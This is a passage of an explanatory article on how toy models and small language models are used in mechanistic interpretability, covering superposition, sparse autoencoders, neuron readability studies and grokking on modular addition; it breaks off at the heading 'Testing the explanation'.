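# Small models and toy models as low-cost ways into neural network interpretability

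## What interpretability researchers study, and why model size sets the cost

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training produces those rules by adjusting the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it computes. A network can have anywhere from a handful to trillions of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test of success, which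 is whether people can use their understanding of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can have hundreds of layers. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began instead with language models of two layers or fewer, hoping to find patterns that would reappear in larger ones. Many other researchers took the same approach and chose a testbed, which is a model or family of models that is convenient to study and might teach them about other models. Some testbeds are toy models, very small networks that usually learn from artificial data and show one phenomenon in isolation. Others are ordinary language models that are small or old.

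### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, and so are most of the testbeds. Suppose a transformer has to predict what comes after "Barack Obama spoke first. Then Barack". It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token and the full stop is another, there are seven tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically 768 of them in a small model.

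That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Layers only add, so after *L* layers the residual stream at any position is a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer *k* contributed, and $m_k$ is what that layer's MLP contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the final "Barack", a head computes a weight for each position so far, based on how well the current position's "query" vector matches that position's "key" vector. The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current residual stream. A head that puts most of its weight on the earlier "Obama" can bring that name forward to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. An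 induction head does this for any repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. Different parameters control where a head attends and what it copies, so researchers can analyse the two separately.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the residual stream into a list of numbers typically four times as long, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and projects the result back into the stream. The numbers in the longer list are the values of the MLP's neurons. One neuron might take a high value on politicians' names and push the prediction towards political vocabulary.

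Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last position's vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. "Obama" should score high here, for at least two reasons. The embedding of "Barack" reaches the unembedding directly through the residual stream, bypassing every layer, and raises the score for "Obama" because the two words often occur together in training text. An induction head also raises the score because the name appeared earlier in the text. Researchers can't tell these two routes apart from the output alone, but they can by looking inside the model, because the final vector is a sum whose parts can be examined one by one. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates the arithmetic a little.

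### Features, circuits and the basic tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious parts to start with, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Heads have the same problem.

So researchers also look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as directions in its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). For example, if "is a politician's name" has its own direction, the network can represent a stronger instance by adding a larger multiple of that direction. Researchers have found it hard to settle on a precise definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function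 of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted it was slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal requirement that changing a feature's direction must change the related behaviour. Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, though not the only one. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

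A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the running example, one head can mark the first "Obama" as the token that came after "Barack", and an induction head in a later layer can use that mark to find it. Neither head could do this alone, so describing components one at a time tends to miss how they work together.

One of the four tools that recur in this work is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used linear and nonlinear probes to look for the state of the board inside Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene in the network to show that it uses that information.

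In ablation, the bluntest intervention, a researcher removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measures what gets worse. The result can mislead, because removing a head may push later MLP neurons out of their normal range even if the head had no meaningful role in the behaviour. Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on the original text and on a variant that begins "Barack Smith", then copies one head's output from the second run into the first. If the prediction shifts from "Obama" towards "Smith", that head was carrying the name.

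Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to deal with polysemantic neurons. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to express a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope the dictionary's features will be easier to interpret than the neurons.

### Where the cost comes from

All of these tools become more expensive as the model grows. Pythia, a family of language models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, gives a convenient scale. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built it for this kind of research at the non-profit group EleutherAI.

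Memory is the most obvious constraint. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small, the smallest model in a family that OpenAI released in 2019, takes up about 250 megabytes for its 124 million parameters, which any laptop can hold. The largest Pythia model needs 24 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre graphics card (GPU) with 40 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need nearly fifty such cards just to hold its parameters, and the researcher's code would have to collect activations from all of them. Saving the activations also takes space. The residual stream after every layer takes up about 6 kilobytes per token in the smallest Pythia model and about 370 kilobytes in the largest.

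Some questions require training a network from scratch, sometimes many times with one thing changed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) could do this easily in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* because their model was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from about 3,800 examples. They repeated the training with different random starting points, depths and moduli. Each Pythia model, by contrast, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and even the 70-million-parameter version used 32 GPUs, so few outside researchers can repeat a controlled experiment at that scale.

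Larger models also have more parts to inspect. The modular addition network has 4 attention heads and 512 neurons. Based on the layer sizes that Biderman and colleagues give, the smallest Pythia model has 48 heads and roughly 12,000 neurons, and the largest has 1,440 heads and over 700,000 neurons. Circuits involve combinations of parts, and the number of combinations grows even faster. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the number of pairs of heads in different layers, any of which might work together, rises from 960 to about a million.

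A larger model has more parts to test, and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows faster than the model does. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) estimates this growth for ablation. The compute for one ablation grows in proportion to the number of parameters *N*, and the number of heads grows roughly as $N^{0.33}$, so ablating every head in turn takes compute on the order of $N^{1.33}$. The paper's larger series of models ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, a thousandfold range over which the compute for a full set of ablations grows about ten-thousandfold. Olsson and colleagues tested each ablation on 10,000 examples at every saved stage of training, and they could not complete the full set on the larger series. As a result, they had causal evidence about what induction heads do in small models but mostly correlational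 evidence in large ones.

Probing, ablation and patching all require access to a model's internals, so a bigger budget does not help a researcher who lacks the weights. Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 small or Pythia, but most frontier developers withhold theirs and offer their models only through an app or a programming interface that returns text. Olsson and colleagues could study a 13-billion-parameter model in 2022 because they worked for the company that had trained it.

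### Six testbeds

The table orders the six main testbeds from the most artificial to the most realistic. The parameter counts in the first four rows follow from the layer sizes in the original papers. The figure for Othello-GPT assumes the usual MLP width of four times the model's hidden dimension.

| Testbed | Parameters | Training data | Year | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | 4 to about 12,400 | Random vectors, mostly zeros when features are sparse | 2022 | Elhage and colleagues |
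| Modular addition network | About 227,000 | About 3,800 sums modulo 113 | 2023 | Nanda and colleagues |
| Othello-GPT | About 25 million | 20 million random legal games, or about 112,000 championship games | 2022 | Li and colleagues |
| One- and two-layer language models (attention only) | About 2.4 and 4.7 million, excluding embeddings | Web text | 2021 | Elhage and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Web pages | 2019 | Biderman and colleagues (size) |
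| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, a public collection of mostly English text; about 300 billion tokens | 2023 | Biderman and colleagues |

A larger model is not always more realistic. Most of the smallest Pythia model's parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, leaving only about 19 million for the computation in between. Othello-GPT has more parameters for that computation, but its vocabulary consists of 60 board squares and it has never processed English text. A testbed can be unrepresentative because of its small size, artificial task or unusual architecture, and any of these may explain why a finding fails to generalise.

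### What can carry over

A finding from a small model carries over if it also holds when someone tests it in a larger one, but this isn't guaranteed. Olsson and colleagues quote an older analogy that if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy, there would be little point in studying any animals except humans and a few domestic ones. How similar networks are is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether a general phenomenon, a specific mechanism or a research method is supposed to carry over, as induction heads illustrate.

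The phenomenon is a regularity you can describe without mentioning any particular weights. Transformers with more than one layer form induction heads early in training, at about the time they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues saw this in two-layer models and in every larger model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters.

The mechanism is the sequence of steps inside the model that produces a behaviour. In the small Anthropic models, an earlier head labels each token with the token before it, and the induction head looks for a label that matches the current token. GPT-2 shows signs of a second circuit that produces the same behaviour. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes along its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. This circuit needs information about position in the residual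 stream, which GPT-2 adds and the small models do not, so the difference is not due to size. A researcher who checked only the behaviour would wrongly conclude that the circuit from the small models accounted for every induction head.

Researchers can test for induction heads by feeding a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads attend to the token that followed the current one the first time. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, applied this test to the public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found likely induction heads in both. A method like this can work on other models even if the finding that first made it useful does not hold in them.

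It is easier to check whether a phenomenon carries over to a larger model than whether a mechanism does. Measurements of behaviour during training can establish a phenomenon, and a developer could publish those without releasing the model. Testing a claim about a mechanism requires interventions inside the larger model, so the compute needed for ablation and the lack of access to weights matter most for these claims.

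## Toy models of superposition

When a neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things, researchers can't check its behaviour against a list of the features the model stores, because no such list exists. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. They trained very small networks to represent a known set of features in fewer dimensions than there were features, then looked at which features the networks represented and which direction they used for each.

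### The network and its data

The network receives a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The arithmetic below is easier with *p* = 1 − *S*, the probability that a feature is active. The network compresses the *n* inputs into *m* hidden numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to restore the originals:

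$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column *i* of the matrix *W*, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden layer, and a column close to zero means the network has dropped the feature. The bias *b* lets the network output an average value for a dropped feature. A negative bias can also remove small amounts of noise.

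Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Importance represents how much a feature would help a real network with its task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart. Sparsity also occurs in real data, since most tokens in a text have nothing to do with any particular famous person.

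If two features have directions that aren't at right angles, activity in one leaks into the output for the other. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. In a linear version of the network, without the ReLU, the interference from an extra feature always adds at least as much loss as representing that feature removes, so the network represents only the *m* most important features. With the ReLU, the best arrangement depends on *p*.

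### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two equally important features share a single hidden number, with weights +1 and −1 and no bias. The hidden number is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

Suppose only the first feature is active, at 0.7. The first output is 0.7, which is right. The second would be −0.7, but the ReLU turns it into zero, which is also right. Errors arise only when both features are active. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and each is off by 0.4. Both outputs always miss by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected cost is

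$$L_{\text{share}} = p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

Alternatively, the network can give the dimension to one feature and always output the mean, *p*/2, for the other. The first feature then costs nothing and the second costs its variance:

$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Sharing is cheaper whenever *p* is below 4/7.

| Probability that a feature is active (*p*) | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping one feature |
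|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.1042 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

At *p* = 0.1, dropping a feature produces about nine times as much loss as sharing a dimension. The gap widens as features get rarer, because dropping a feature adds loss every time it appears, while sharing adds loss only when both features appear together. The threshold below which sharing gives the lower loss also depends on importance. If the second feature has importance *I*, no greater than the first feature's importance of 1, the threshold is *p* = 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). For a second feature a tenth as important as the first, this is 0.16.

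These formulas compare fixed arrangements, but training can produce others. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias and found that the best weights can differ from round numbers like +1 and −1. McGrath also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are common and important, both can get a weight of about 0.71 with the same sign, so each output is the average of the two inputs. In the example above, this gives exactly the same loss as dropping one feature and outputting its mean.

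### The phase change

Elhage and colleagues mapped the two-feature case by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and *p*, the probability that a feature is nonzero, from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each combination and discarded the worst. The second feature was either not represented, shared a dimension with the first or had its own dimension, and the borders between these outcomes were mostly sharp. The researchers compare these sharp changes to a phase change such as water freezing. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and where two curves cross, the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other.

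Three outside groups reproduced the basic results before publication, using their own code. One replicator, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, found that the map looked quite different with other activation functions. Modern language models generally don't use plain ReLU neurons, so we can learn little about them from the map's exact borders.

### Pentagons and other shapes

When a network represents five features of varying importance in two hidden dimensions, its solution changes as the features get rarer. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is active 20% of the time, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the least important. At 10%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

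Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. A feature at full strength therefore adds about 0.31 to the output of each neighbour and about −0.81 to the outputs of the two features further away. The ReLU alone removes the negative interference, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive interference. Slightly longer feature vectors compensate for the bias.

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality:

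$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and one in an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension and the five together use both available dimensions.

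They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions over a wide range of sparsities. The average room per feature might have shrunk smoothly as features got rarer, but it stuck at 1 and then at 1/2. Individual features clustered at a handful of fractions, each of which matches a geometric shape:

| Shape | Features stored | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature |
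|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how to arrange mutually repelling points on a sphere. This is because when features are very sparse, usually at most one is active, and minimising the loss then amounts to spreading the feature directions apart. A network with many dimensions tends to split the features into small groups at right angles to each other, so that each feature interferes only with the few others in its group. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a pair pointing in opposite directions. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair gets 1/2, instead of all five getting 3/5.

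The shapes deform when some features are rarer than others. Elhage and colleagues started with five features in a regular pentagon and made one gradually rarer, and the other four moved into its space. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature was no longer represented. They suspected that the geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy network, since real features differ in importance and frequency and rarely occur independently.

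### Storage and computation

The network described so far only stores its inputs and reproduces them. A language model also has to compute with its features, so Elhage and colleagues trained a second toy network to output the absolute value of each input. Its hidden layer has ReLU neurons, and the inputs now range from −1 to 1. Without superposition, the task takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With 40 neurons, the network could compute exact absolute values for only 20 of its 100 features this way.

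When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. Polysemantic neurons began to appear when features were active about 10% of the time, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network performed useful but approximate calculations on overlapping features. In some networks, one neuron stored two features with unequal weights, so that only one of the features received much interference, and a second neuron suppressed the harmful part of that interference.

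Many neurons in the intermediate range had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights. Such a neuron would seem to have a single meaning if you looked only at the inputs that activated it most strongly, but its weaker activations would show the other features. Elhage and colleagues noted that researchers had already seen neurons like this in language models. The importance of weak activations later became a central question in the dispute over whether neurons are interpretable.

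Taking absolute values is a simple calculation that treats each feature separately. It provides little evidence about how far superposition can support the multi-step reasoning that researchers most want to trace in language models.

### What the toy model assumes

The toy model's biggest advantage is that the experimenter knows how many features there are, how often each one is active and how much each one matters. Nobody knows these things about a language model, so nobody can place a real model on the phase map.

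The main experiments also assume that features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues relaxed this assumption in smaller tests and found different arrangements. Features that always appear together tend to get directions at right angles, since they would otherwise interfere constantly. If there isn't room for that, they get neighboring directions, and if they are common enough, the network merges them into one. Features that never appear together tend to get opposite directions. In one network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten co-occurring features, features within the same group had almost no overlap, even though the network stored twice as many features as it had dimensions.

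A further assumption is that each feature is a direction and its strength is the distance along that direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with steering vectors, which are added to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Two other vectors each worked for their own task but steered towards an unrelated third task when added together. Neither result fits a simple picture in which lengthening a vector strengthens the same feature and adding two vectors produces both features. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they show that models can respond to directions in complicated ways, but not that models normally store features like this. Hewitt accepts that linear probes and ordinary steering often work well.

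### Looking for superposition in language models

In 2022, the best evidence that the toy model resembled real networks was that it accounted for known facts about polysemantic neurons. Neurons that respond to a single feature often occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones, as they do in the absolute-value network. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer.

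Polysemantic neurons are only indirect evidence of superposition. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition in neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but the reverse doesn't hold. A layer with 100 neurons could store exactly 100 features at right angles to each other, each spread over many neurons. Every neuron would then appear to respond to a mixture of features, but the features wouldn't interfere with each other or outnumber the dimensions.

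Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore ran a more quantitative test in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They started from the same toy network and controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting how strongly training shrank or enlarged the weights. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law in the number of dimensions, *m*, only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law. With a lot of superposition, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* for many different frequency distributions. This is because two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, and interference adds to the loss in proportion to squared overlap.

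They then treated each token in the vocabulary of open language models as a feature, and found that the overlap between token vectors and the part of the loss that depends on model size both shrank at about that 1/*m* rate. Some overlap was inevitable, because 50,000 token vectors can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. The matching rate is better evidence, although it could have other causes, and tokens are only a convenient stand-in for the features a model uses internally. Superposition could explain how larger models improve even if pentagons and tetrahedra never occur in them, because the test doesn't depend on those shapes.

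### How toy models exposed feature absorption

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to recover the overlapping features, and this work inspired the use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do so. Researchers can also test SAEs on toy data, because they made up the features and can check whether the SAE finds them. David Chanin and colleagues used this approach in *A is for Absorption* (2024) to study a failure they named feature absorption.

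Absorption happens when one feature implies another, as "is the word *short*" implies "starts with S". Suppose a model represents these two features as directions at right angles. An SAE with one entry for each feature would use both entries on the word "short". If each has strength 1, their total strength is 2. The SAE could instead use a single entry pointing halfway between the two directions, with strength √2, or about 1.41. Both options reproduce the activation perfectly, but training penalises an SAE for using more entries or larger strengths, so it favours the single entry.

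The SAE still needs its "starts with S" entry for other words, but this entry must now be zero on "short". The SAE can achieve this by subtracting the strength of the "short" direction from that of the "starts with S" direction, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. A researcher who checked the entry only on "snake" and "seven" would think it detected every word beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues found similar gaps in SAEs trained on real language models, and training a larger SAE doesn't reliably fix them.

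Absorption comes from how SAEs are trained, and it would occur even if the model had no superposition, since the two directions in this example don't overlap. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give absorption as one reason for going back to the model's own neurons.

### Neurons turned out to be more readable than expected

Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons corresponding to a single clear feature seemed rare in large language models, and many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons. Several studies in 2026 found that this view was too pessimistic.

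Arora and colleagues asked how many components of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, are needed to make a verb agree with its subject. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked components by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average values. The model has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons at each token position, but about 200 were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.

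Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs over neurons partly because researchers had treated the entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream as its neurons. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations inside the MLP, which form a longer vector. Arora and colleagues think these activations work better because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which encourages features to line up with single activations. The toy model shows the same effect. In its basic version, which has no nonlinear function in the hidden layer, a researcher can rotate the hidden directions without changing the output, so no single entry has a particular meaning. In the absolute-value version, each neuron has its own ReLU, and many features line up with neurons.

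In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Gospels, and adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

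Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claims. Neurons in most current language models can take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job.

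Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, whose last layer had once seemed to contain almost no readable neurons. After Cammarata changed parts of the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Instead of combining unrelated things, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

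According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center was also sceptical, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

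Later measurements support this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Two hundred neurons may explain how a verb agrees with its subject, but fully explaining a single prediction would involve far more.

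### How much of the toy model survives

The InceptionV1 result undercuts one of the original arguments for the toy model. Elhage and colleagues had argued that the late layers were unreadable because later features are rarer and so more likely to be in superposition. Cammarata's retrained networks learned from the same images, so rare features alone can't have made those layers unreadable.

The mathematics of the toy model still holds, because it only covers the case where features are sparse, independent and too numerous for the available dimensions. It is also compatible with clean neurons, and the absolute-value network has plenty of them when its features are common enough. But the toy model can't represent similarity between features. Its features differ only in how often they occur and how much they matter, so a network without room for every kind of car can't use a general concept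 of "car" instead. If real networks usually save space by using broader concepts, the toy model leaves out an important alternative to superposition.

Some of the disagreement is also about how to count features. A neuron with unrelated functions at its positive and negative poles has two clean poles by Cammarata's method. In the toy model it would be an antipodal pair, two features sharing one dimension, which is the simplest form of superposition.

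The studies of neurons provide even less evidence about the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linda Linsefors argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. The sizes of real models support the first point. In the largest Pythia model, over 700,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, at most 5,120 of their output directions could be at right angles to each other.

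Overlap between features in the residual stream should also affect the connections between components. Two unrelated features can appear strongly connected just because their directions overlap, an effect called interference. Anthropic researchers had seen possible examples in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens, but they had no further evidence that interference was responsible. To study interference in a model small enough to examine in detail, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether it helped or harmed the model's predictions.

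## Networks trained on modular addition

A network trained on modular addition has to calculate, whereas most toy models of superposition only store and reproduce their inputs. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed modulus. On a clock, for example, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, so 10 + 5 = 3 modulo 12. The task suits interpretability because researchers can list every possible question and its answer, while the network learns its own method during training. It became popular because networks learn it in an odd pattern.

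### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to complete tables of arithmetic operations after seeing only some of the entries (*Grokking*, 2022). Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to infer any such structure from the entries it saw.

In their most dramatic run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little improvement over chance for 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy only after nearly a million. They named this late jump grokking. It was surprising because a network that has memorised its training data but fails on other data normally shows little sign of improving.

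The delay depends on how much of the table is used for training. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and test entries rises together, but the delay grows quickly as the amount of data falls. For one 120 × 120 table, when training used 25–30% of the data, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. Power and colleagues left weight decay out of the division run to show how long the delay could become.

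### The algorithm inside the network

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what was changing inside a network during the delay. They trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. The transformer had a 128-dimensional residual stream and took the tokens *a*, *b* and an equals sign as input. They trained it for 40,000 passes through the data with a weight decay of 1. It fitted the training sums early and generalised after about 10,000 passes.

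The trained network begins by turning each number into an angle. Its embedding table places *a* on a circle, at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{113},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{113}\right)$$

where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once in order. With *k* = 14 they go round fourteen times. The network keeps several circles with different frequencies in the residual stream at once.

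It then adds the angles of *a* and *b*. If *a* sits at angle $\theta$ on one of the circles and *b* at angle $\varphi$, the school identities for the sum are

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

These require multiplication, and a purely linear layer can't multiply two inputs together. An attention head can do it approximately, because it multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight that also depends on the input. Two of the four heads did this, each for a single frequency. The other two only made the circles larger, perhaps because weight decay had kept the embeddings small. The MLP computed the remaining products.

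Finally, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each number $\alpha_k$ is the weight of one frequency. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine in the sum does so when *c* is the correct answer.

### A worked example with modulus 7

Take *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. Their sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

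$$\cos: (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

$$\sin: (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) \approx 0.97$$

The point (−0.22, 0.97) is at 102.9 degrees, exactly where 2 sits. The network doesn't look up the nearest number, however. It scores all seven candidates, and here each frequency has equal weight:

| Answer *c* | Score from *k* = 1 | Score from *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
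| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours still score 0.62. Adding a second changes these scores to 2 and 0.40, because the two waves both peak at the right answer but partly cancel at its neighbours. A third frequency, *k* = 3, would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

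A single frequency is much less reliable with modulus 113. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. That answer scores −0.99 with *k* = 35, which rules it out. But an answer wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 with both frequencies, so the network needs a third, *k* = 52, to lower that score. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points, each used three or four frequencies, most of which the main network had not used.

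### Testing the explanation

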